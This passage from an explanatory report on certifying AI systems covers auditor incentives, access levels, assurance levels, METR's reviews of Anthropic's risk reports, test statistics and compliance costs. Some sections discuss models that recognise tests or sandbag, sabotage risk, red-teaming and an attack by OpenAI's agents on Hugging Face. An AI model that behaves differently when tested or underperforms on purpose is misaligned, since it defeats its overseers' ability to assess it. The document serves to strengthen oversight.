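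None of the six appears to have publicly named an auditor for the accord by 4 December. OpenAI came closest with its November agreements, but it did not describe any of the four assessors as the accord's external auditor. The assessors' tasks are also narrower than an audit of the company's controls as a whole. Apollo Research, for example, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behavior.

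### Who chooses the certifier and who pays

Under SB 813 the developer chooses and pays its certifier. The same is usually true of notified bodies in the EU. This arrangement is simple, costs the public little and lets a developer find a certifier that understands its product. But a certifier who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs".

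SB 813's ban on payment for results doesn't remove a certifier's financial incentive to go easy on a large client. Suppose a certifier earns $6 million a year in flat fees, half of it from one developer. If a critical report raises the chance of losing that client from 10 to 40 per cent, it costs the certifier an average of 30 per cent of $3 million, or $900,000. If the state rechecks 1 report in 20, always detects softening in the reports it rechecks, and penalizes the certifier with the loss of a year's revenue, the average penalty for softening a report is 5 per cent of $6 million, or $300,000. A certifier that cared only about money would therefore soften the report. If the state rechecked 1 report in 5, the average penalty would be $1.2 million, which is more than the $900,000 loss, so the same certifier would report honestly. These figures are illustrative, and real certifiers also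 have consciences and reputations.

Certifiers can depend on developers for more than fees. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This shows that an evaluator without its own computing budget may need the developer's goodwill to investigate at all, though it does not show that METR softened its findings.

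If the state assigned certifiers, the developer could still pay but could not reward a friendly certifier with the next contract. In the example, the certifier's expected loss from a critical report would fall from $900,000 to almost nothing, and rechecking 1 report in 20 would deter dishonest reports. But the state would need to know which certifiers could handle which systems. An expert in loan-scoring tools might be unable to investigate a model that hides its intentions, and a developer could lose weeks explaining its systems to the wrong team.

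Certifiers could receive their fees from a pooled fund that developers pay into, instead of from the developers they certify. In June Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators to keep them financially independent of any one developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. A pooled fund could also buy computing time, which would have spared METR from relying on OpenAI's credits.

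However, a pooled fund does little if developers still choose the certifier. If the fund pays $200,000 to whichever certifier the developer picks, the certifier still has a reason to please the developer. Pooling removes that reason only if someone other than the developer assigns the certifier. California's November recommendations consider assignment, and they also propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. But the surcharge would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, and the auditors' income would still come from the AI companies.

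### The Gujarat experiment

There is good experimental evidence on these arrangements, though it concerns factories. In Gujarat, India, plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits from auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator.

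The researchers randomly selected about half of the 473 plants in the sample for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Each plant in the new system got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

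Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. The auditors' readings tended to cluster just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by honest error. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants' pollution then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal spread between plants.

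Because the plants were selected at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain these results, so the experiment is strong evidence that the way auditors are hired and paid can corrupt their reports. However, it tested several changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if a legislature adopted the pooled fund without the rechecks.

This would carry over to some kinds of AI audit better than others. The experiment relied on a physical quantity, a legal limit and a second measurement that could expose a false one. Bias audits of hiring tools are fairly similar, because there are many employers, the audits resemble one another, and a second auditor can run the same calculation on the same data. Frontier models are harder. If one team probes a model for two months and finds no sign of deception, and another team then finds some, the first team may have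 been dishonest, less skilled or unlucky. The assumption in the example above that a recheck always exposes a softened report would no longer hold.

Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified auditors. If only three organisations can examine a frontier model during training, a developer can guess who is coming and try to stay on good terms with all three, and it could offer their staff jobs. The Gujarat plants also faced a regulator that could punish pollution, whereas no US developer yet risks a penalty for an unfavourable IVO report.

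### Competing private certifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who advised on California's November recommendations, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) for letting developers choose their own regulator. In their scheme, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Each developer must hire one of them. The private regulators write detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to reach the required outcome at lower cost, while the government supervises them and can revoke their licences.

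Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while private regulators could hire specialists and profit from inventing better tests. A private regulator that found a way to detect false refunds in a day instead of a month could charge the start-up less and win business from rival regulators. The early version of SB 813 was close to this idea, since private bodies would have proposed their own plans for reducing risk and certified models under them.

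However, developers may choose a regulator for its leniency rather than its efficiency. A regulator can cut its price by finding a faster test or by skipping one, and the developer may not care which. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and rely on the government to catch regulators that fail to achieve the required outcome.

Judging regulators by their clients' results could work well for frequent harms. If one regulator's clients pay 3 wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations and another's pay 30, the government will see the difference within weeks. Judging them by rare disasters is much harder. Suppose a lax regulator has ten clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic accident in any year (an illustrative figure). The chance that none of them has an accident in five years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent, so the regulator would probably have a perfect record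 when its licence came up for review.

A government could not wait for outcomes to judge the certifiers of frontier models, so it would have to examine their work directly. That takes technical staff and money, and private regulators were attractive because governments are short of both. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an early version of California's auditor scheme, which would have enrolled auditors and taken complaints about them. If each recheck of a frontier assessment used as much computing as METR's investigation of OpenAI, ten a year would add $4 million in computing costs, not including staff.

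## Carrying out an assessment and stating what it proves

Even a competent and independent certifier can report only on what it had the access and time to examine. Readers of its certificate may assume that it examined more. They need to know how the certifier reached its verdict to judge what the certificate proves.

### From scope to publication

The firm and the certifier first agree on a claim that testing could disprove, such as "callers who falsely claim to have a supervisor's approval get a refund in no more than 5 of 1,000 conversations". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes the same approach for frontier developers, where evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims.

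The scope must also cover the right system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess one part correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. The developer may use a riskier version internally or relax a filter after the test. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as the refund agent's model and payment tool are. Safeguards on the public product do little to limit the risk if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server.

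The next step is an access agreement, which sets out what the certifier may see, how it must protect that information and what it may publish. Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. The paper suggests logging which files reviewers open and keeping sensitive documents in a dedicated review room. The certifier's test questions need protection too. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on them without the auditor's consent, because a model trained on the questions can pass without being any safer.

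The certifier then reads documents and interviews staff. Homewood and colleagues recommend turning a developer's safety framework into a list of controls and checking each one. If the start-up promises to test for false claims of approval before every release, the certifier can ask to see the test results for the last six releases and find out who could have stopped a release after a bad result. Interviews help show whether staff follow the written procedure. Employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior management, although they may also censor themselves.

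Before testing, the certifier should write down which tests it will run and what will count as a failure, so that it cannot change the pass mark after seeing the results. It can repeat a sample of the developer's tests to check the reported scores, and then run others the developer has never seen. It should also confirm that the version it is testing is the one customers use.

The developer sees the draft findings and can point out factual errors. Suppose the certifier counts 34 wrong refunds, and the start-up shows that 4 of them went to test accounts that were owed the money. The certifier should change the count to 30. If the start-up only argues that 30 in 10,000 is a good result, the certifier should record the argument and leave the finding unchanged.

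The certifier then publishes its verdict. Brundage and colleagues want the report to state the scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. The developer's board would get the full text, and the public could get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against the developer.

### What different levels of access allow

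*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the ability to train the model further.

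A certifier that can use only the public product can still prove that a fault exists, since one example, such as a wrong refund, is enough. It will struggle to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the product's filters may block a request that the model would have answered, and usage limits may prevent the certifier from running enough tests. A developer can solve both problems by providing an interface with the filters off and higher limits, which does not require revealing any of the model's internals.

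Grey-box access lets a certifier learn more from each test. Suppose the agent refuses a false refund claim. The word probabilities might show that it was almost certain to refuse, or that it had a 40 per cent chance of paying and the certifier happened to see a refusal. White-box access also lets the certifier train the model to try to bring out a hidden ability. If serious training fails to bring it out, that is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a refusal is.

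Even full access to the weights does not show how a developer makes decisions, so a certifier needs internal records, such as incident reports, test results and the reasons for approving a release. It also needs time, because a few days may be enough to run existing tests but are hardly enough to design new ones and investigate odd results. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe exceed 20 working days.

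The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be appropriate for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a larger change or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

Certifiers with deep access to a system still need to observe its ordinary use. As *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out, a company's own teams have the best view of the technology, but users and outside researchers often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. A certifier could study the refund agent's weights for months without learning that callers had found a new story to tell it.

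### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Typical time and access | Example of a supportable conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
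| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, decision records and interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the developer's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The developer has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Highly sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
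| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The developer complied with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At the first two levels, the auditor assumes that the developer is not trying to deceive it. That may be reasonable for a developer that volunteers for an audit, but less so for one that would lose the right to sell a model by failing. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. They call the definitions preliminary, and two auditors could still disagree about which level an assessment had reached.

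### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of Anthropic among the first audits at AAL-1.

The first 2026 review concerned sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of an internal review. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR judged that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although some details from one passage could have been released with little downside.

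METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections. The model might have recognised some of the tests, and Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. In private answers, Anthropic gave more detail about a scan of the training environments, which led METR to downgrade one objection. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The flaws had probably made the model look more capable than it was, which was slightly reassuring, but they also made METR expect more undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

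The second review covered the risk that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so employees who put the chance at 1 per cent and 45 per cent would have given the same answer.

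Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR could not have found this error without Anthropic's private correspondence. It dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

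METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but it accepted that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating dangerous research. This was reasonable for a model already in use, but a certifier deciding before release would have no record of public use. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information.

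According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, work began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared its private evidence. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two final versions on 27 April, and published the final versions on 8 May. The nine weeks gave Anthropic time to reply, but by then it had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply. METR also did not review the risk report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees.

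Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared. Still, if a developer can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than those it blocks.

In October Anthropic broadened METR's access and gave up the veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the new access "employee-like". Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic staff may discuss most matters with them as they would with a colleague, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may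 say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a certifier runs *n* independent tests of a system and sees no failures. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, the certifier sets this chance to 5 per cent:

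(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 clean tests, the certifier can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and with 3,000, below 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 tests would all come out clean at most about 5 per cent of the time.

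A low failure rate can still mean many failures. A system that handles 10 million requests a day and fails on 0.1 per cent of them fails 10,000 times a day. To support a claim of fewer than 10 failures a day, or one in a million requests, the certifier would need about 3 million tests without a failure. That may be possible if software can detect failures, but hardly if an expert has to read every answer.

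When some tests fail, the certifier can give a range for the true failure rate. If the refund agent makes 30 wrong refunds in 10,000 conversations, its true rate is probably between about 0.2 and 0.4 per cent, which is below the limit of 0.5 per cent. With 3 wrong refunds in 1,000 conversations, the observed rate would be the same, but the range would be about 0.06 to 0.9 per cent, so the certifier could not rule out that the agent exceeded the limit.

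These calculations assume independent tests. If a certifier writes 30 scripts and runs each ten times, it has 300 conversations. But if the agent nearly always responds to the same script in the same way, the certifier has learned about only 30 cases, and the upper bound is close to 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The tests must also resemble real use, because a thousand conversations in English provide little evidence about callers who speak Spanish.

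### Why deliberate misuse is different

The calculation assumes that future requests are random draws from the same pool as the tests. Ordinary customers' requests may come close to this, but attackers' requests do not, because attackers search for requests that make the system fail.

Suppose one in 100,000 possible phrasings persuades the refund agent to reveal another customer's address. A certifier that tries 3,000 random phrasings has a 97 per cent chance of finding none that work. If it finds none, it would correctly report a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. An attacker whose software tries 100,000 phrasings has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then use that phrasing on every call and post it online, and the failure rate may be close to 100 per cent for anyone who copies it.

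Certifiers also use red-teaming, in which specialists actively try to defeat a system's safeguards. The result depends on the specialists' skill and can't be turned into a failure rate for all attackers. A certifier can instead report the testers' effort, for example that two experienced testers with black-box access spent 80 hours and found no method that worked. This gives readers some idea of how much effort an attacker might need. A bank might reasonably ask for more hours of testing than a small shop would.

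### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. Signs of a test make a caller's story less credible, so an agent that detects them might refuse a false refund claim that it would have accepted from a real customer. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that tests may therefore underestimate risk for the systems that most need scrutiny.

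Test results can be much weaker evidence if an agent recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 provide evidence about its behaviour with real customers, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. If it recognises every test, the clean result proves nothing about ordinary use. A certifier will rarely know what share of the tests the agent recognised.

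Test results can still be useful when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that fails a test has a fault whether or not it recognised the test, and a model may notice a test and behave no differently. But there is some evidence that developers' tests miss problems. In its sabotage review, METR pointed to minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected.

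Certifiers can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real customer conversations with names and account details removed. They can run the same task with and without hints that it is a test and compare the results. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. However, a model may not write down everything that affects its answer, and METR recommended more research into reasoning that hides misbehaviour. With grey-box or white-box access, certifiers can look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity too. None of these methods can yet rule out that the model recognised the test, so certifiers should state on the certificate which methods they used and what doubt remains.

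### A certificate for the refund agent

A certifier could word its certificate for the refund agent as follows. All the details are invented.

> From 5 to 30 October 2026 we tested version 2.3 of the refund agent as the phone company uses it, with a refund limit of $200. We had black-box access, read the start-up's test records and interviewed four employees, but did not examine the underlying model's training or weights. In each of 10,000 different conversations in English, a tester falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved a refund. The agent paid 30 times. We estimate that it wrongly pays between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent of such claims, which is within the agreed limit of 0.5 per cent. In 3,000 other conversations, a tester asked for another customer's address, and the agent never revealed one. At 95 per cent confidence, this supports a failure rate below 0.1 per cent for requests like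 those we tested. Two specialists also spent 80 hours trying to make the agent reveal an address and failed, but attackers with more time or skill might succeed. We ran 500 of the conversations with and without signs of a test and found no clear difference, but we cannot rule out that the agent recognised our tests and behaved more cautiously. This certificate covers only version 2.3 in this use, and ends on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the start-up changes the model, the tools or the refund limit.

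## Estimating what compliance costs

When the refund agent's certificate ends, the start-up has to pay for another one. The certifier's fee is only part of the cost, and often not the largest part.

### The parts of the cost

| Part | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Documents and controls | Mostly fixed: a firm writes its procedures once and adapts them for each new system |
| Staff time | Partly fixed (learning the rules), partly per system (answering the certifier's questions) |
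| Certifier's fee | Grows with the number of systems and the depth of the assessment |
| Computing for tests | Grows with the number of systems and the strictness of the claim |
| Repairs | Depends on the faults the certifier finds |
| Renewal | Recurs every year, or whenever the system changes |
| Delay to release | Grows with the sales the new version would have brought in |

If a firm spends a fixed amount *F* on compliance plus *v* on each of its *n* systems, its average cost per system is *F*/*n* + *v*. With illustrative figures of $200,000 in fixed costs and $100,000 per system, a firm with one system pays $300,000, while a firm with ten pays an average of $120,000 per system.

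Computing costs can be trivial or large, depending on the number of tests. At an illustrative five cents a conversation, 3,000 tests cost $150. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure, which would cost $150,000.

Repair costs are hard to classify. If a certifier finds that a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, the provider has to pay for the repair, but a careful provider would have fixed the fault anyway. Counting all repairs as a cost of certification makes certification look more expensive than it is.

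### The 2021 estimate for the European Commission

Many of the figures in the European debate go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The study estimated the future AI Act's costs while the Commission was still preparing its proposal. The researchers came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. They listed the tasks that each planned requirement would create, estimated the hours with standard tables from Germany's statistical office, and converted the hours into money. They then discussed the results with companies, accreditation bodies and standards organisations.

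Researchers estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 for an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17 per cent of the development cost. Nearly two-thirds of this was for robustness, accuracy and human oversight. They expected costs in 2025 to be about 36 per cent lower, because firms would do some of the work without a law and would get faster with practice.

An outside examination of the product would add between €16,800 and €23,000. A new quality management system would cost the most, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A firm with several AI products could spread most of that cost across them.

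The study excluded the cost of outside lawyers and consultants because it varies so much from firm to firm. Legal experts' rates ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour. At those rates, a hundred hours of advice, for example, would cost €25,000 to €160,000, which could be several times the cost of meeting the requirements.

The estimates are also out of date because the law changed after the researchers made them. Under the Act as adopted, the start-up that sorts job applications assesses its own tool and doesn't pay a notified body. It still needs a quality management system, which is the largest cost in the estimates.

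Two much higher figures soon circulated, both from a press release by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also said that a smaller firm using a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that Mueller had probably applied the 17 per cent to all AI investment, although the study assumed that only about 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk. If high-risk systems cost as much to build as others, correcting this alone reduces €31 billion to about €3 billion. The €400,000 was probably the highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance, and only a firm with no quality system would pay it.

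Mueller's critics, quoted in Tech Monitor, called such a firm a "truly exceptional case" because most of the companies concerned already had quality systems under product safety law. That is plausible for a lift manufacturer but much less so for a software start-up. Renda and colleagues themselves warned that firms in lightly regulated industries might have to build a quality system from scratch, which could keep new competitors out. The total of €31 billion was badly wrong, but €400,000 is a reasonable upper estimate of first-year costs for a small firm with no existing quality system.

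### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

When the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, it had to estimate how much the lack of harmonised standards would add to compliance costs. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate of €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers of high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification. In a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary initiative to prepare for the Act, one in five expected costs to rise by more than 80 per cent without the standards, and two in five expected smaller increases. Commission staff used these answers to derive an average increase of 34 per cent, or €68 million to €204 million a year.

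The average looks too low for the answers it came from. Taking 80 per cent for the top group and the midpoints of the other ranges gives exactly 34 per cent only if the 40 per cent of respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out raises the average to about 57 per cent and the extra cost to between €113 million and €340 million a year. Both averages reflect what companies expected from duties that had not started, and companies that wanted a postponement had a reason to predict large increases.

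The Commission estimated that its AI proposals would save €297 million to €433 million a year. About €223 million of that came from dropping a duty on firms to train their staff in AI, which has little to do with certification. Most of the rest was a cost increase that postponement would avoid, so it would not reduce existing costs. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers the whole package of digital reforms. All these estimates are for the Commission's proposals, not the regulation the EU adopted in July 2026.

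Industry estimates tend to be higher. According to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the German AI Association estimated in 2025 that compliance costs €300,000 a year, of which more than €200,000 is for certification and €100,000 for personnel. This is over four times what Renda and colleagues expected a quality system to cost each year. The association represents companies that would have to pay, and a provider that assesses its own system would pay for certification only if it chose to buy a certificate.

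A certifier wants the job, so it has a reason to quote a low price. Its quote may assume a narrow scope and a client whose documents are already in order. A buyer can use the quote to estimate the fee, but should ask what a second round of tests would cost if the first finds a fault.

Certification also costs the public money. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (Legislative Analyst's Office, January 2026) assesses a proposed California ballot initiative for a state commission that would oversee frontier companies, approve their safety plans and certify evaluators. It puts the likely cost at tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would generally cover through fees and penalties. A Senate floor analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 described the cost to the state's Department of Justice as unknown but potentially significant. It gave a figure only for the courts, where an eight-hour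 day costs about $10,500.

### A certificate and a three-month delay

The start-up introduced earlier has yearly revenue of $2 million, and the large developer has yearly revenue of $2 billion. Suppose each spends $300,000 on documents, staff time and a certifier, then waits three months for the certificate. Each wants to release a new version that would raise its sales by 20 per cent. These figures are illustrative.

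| | Start-up | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | $300,000 (15% of yearly revenue) | $300,000 (0.015%) |
| Sales lost to the delay | $100,000 (5%) | $100 million (5%) |
| Total | $400,000 (20%) | $100.3 million (about 5%) |

The certification fee takes a thousand times larger share of the start-up's revenue than of the large developer's, but the delay takes the same share of both. The large developer loses far more to the delay than to the fee, so it would willingly pay a certifier ten times as much to finish a month earlier.

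The delay would be worse for a start-up that has not launched anything yet. If it spends $100,000 a month on salaries and rent, three months of waiting costs it another $300,000. If it has raised enough money for a year, it will have spent a quarter of that before it can make its first sale.

The example understates the large developer's assessment costs, because assessing a frontier model takes far more computing and expertise than assessing a hiring tool. But even a $10 million assessment would take only 0.5 per cent of the developer's revenue.

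### Scarce certifiers

The same assessment can cost more and take longer if too few certifiers are available. Medical devices are the nearest European precedent, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation moved almost all medical software into higher risk classes. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is now in class IIa or higher, so its manufacturer generally needs a notified body to assess it.

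Interviews and a workshop for the 2021 study suggested that notified bodies rarely, if ever, examined and tested finished medical products that contained software. They lacked the expertise, could not test software exhaustively, and feared legal consequences if they missed a harmful defect. Instead, they usually assessed manufacturers' quality systems and technical documents. A shortage of expertise can therefore lead a certifier to check documents instead of testing the product. This evidence is several years old and comes from people's accounts, not from measured waiting times or fees, so it gives no reliable estimate of how long an AI provider would wait.

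A queue for assessment can grow quickly. If 60 providers a year need an assessment and certifiers can complete only 40 (illustrative figures), then after three years 60 providers are waiting and a new applicant has to wait eighteen months. Training more assessors helps, but only once they have learned the job.

Prices would probably rise as well. Renda and colleagues expected assessments to be expensive in the early years, when many firms would need one and few notified bodies would offer them, and to become cheaper as certifiers gained experience. A shortage of certifiers could also favour large firms. In the example above, avoiding the delay is worth up to $100 million to the large developer and at most $100,000 to the start-up. If certifiers sell early appointments to the highest bidder, the large developer can easily outbid the start-up. A scheme could prevent this by requiring certifiers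 to take applications in the order they arrive, or by reserving some appointments for small firms.

In its proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission warned that delays in designating assessment bodies and a lack of standards could significantly raise compliance costs. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that these problems made the burden on businesses and authorities heavier than expected. In California, the trade groups that opposed AB 1405 complained that the auditing field lacked the resources for complex AI audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

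### Whether the costs entrench large firms

A fixed cost can reduce competition even if every firm pays the same amount. A start-up that cannot pass on a cost of 15 per cent of its revenue may drop its product, sell itself to a larger firm or never launch. Its customers then go to larger rivals, which can spread their fixed costs over more sales. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites work by Engler for the claim that compliance costs can reinforce concentration in AI.

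Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that a €400,000 quality system would cut an average smaller firm's profit by 40 per cent, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 per cent. Using the range from the 2021 study, the set-up cost would be 19 to 33 per cent of one year's profit, followed by about 7 per cent a year for maintenance. His assumed firm is much larger than a typical one, since 94 per cent of the EU's small and medium-sized enterprises are microenterprises. The full cost would be even harder for them to bear, but the AI Act lets them use a simplified quality system.

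Certification costs are more likely to keep out small firms that build applications on other companies' models, since these firms can start with little money. They are unlikely to keep new competitors out of frontier development, because anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford a $300,000 certificate. Nobody can yet measure the effect of the EU's high-risk duties on either group, because the duties do not begin until December 2027. Adding up compliance costs would not settle the matter because, as the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out, such totals leave out the disproportionate effect on small firms and the costs that firms pass on to consumers.

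Legislators can exempt small firms altogether. Illinois's audit requirement has a $500 million revenue threshold, so it would cover the hypothetical large developer but not the start-up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a threshold based on computing power instead, which would exempt the start-up whatever its revenue, because it doesn't train its own models. A drawback of a revenue threshold is that a developer that grows from $490 million to $510 million suddenly has to pay for a full audit.

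A start-up that is legally exempt from certification may still need it to keep customers. If a phone company or an insurer asks every supplier for a certificate, small suppliers have to buy one or lose the business. BSA, a software trade association, made a similar objection to SB 813 in August 2026, because it feared that the law's reference to audits in court cases would turn voluntary audits into something firms were expected to have. BSA's members include large companies such as Adobe, but the concern applies at least as much to small ones.

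Regulators can lighten smaller firms' duties without exempting them entirely. The Commission proposed extending the simplified quality system from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms, and lighter documentation to companies slightly above that size. It expected the documentation change to save each of those larger companies about €2,000 per high-risk system, which would help but is unlikely to determine whether a firm survives.

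A hiring tool can reject the same qualified applicant whether its vendor has 5 employees or 5,000, so a lighter tier for small vendors should remove paperwork and keep the tests. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a vendor provides exactly as much evidence as its customers require, because more evidence costs money and makes penalties more likely. If the lighter tier requires less evidence about harm, small vendors will probably supply less.

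The state can also base its fees on revenue. Under the Californian ballot proposal, a regulated company would pay a registration fee that rises with its revenue in the state. In many cases, it would then also pay up to 0.5 per cent of that revenue each year. For a company earning $2 billion in California, this annual charge could be $10 million. Charging by revenue spreads the regulator's costs more fairly, but companies would still pay for their own documents and staff time.

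### Reusing an audit

A start-up can save more by not paying for the same work twice. Much of the duplication is between a model's developer and the firms that build on the model. Renda and colleagues considered a firm that buys an AI system and retrains it on its own data. They suggested it would be cheapest for the developer and the firm each to have their own training data certified. The developer could then show one certificate to hundreds of customers. A certifier would still need to test the finished product, as the refund agent example showed.

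Providers can also face duplicate assessments when their AI is part of a product that already needs one. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the Commission proposed that when a system falls under two procedures, such as an emotion-recognition system in a medical device, the provider should follow only the one for the product. The savings would depend on how much AI expertise the device's notified body has to add.

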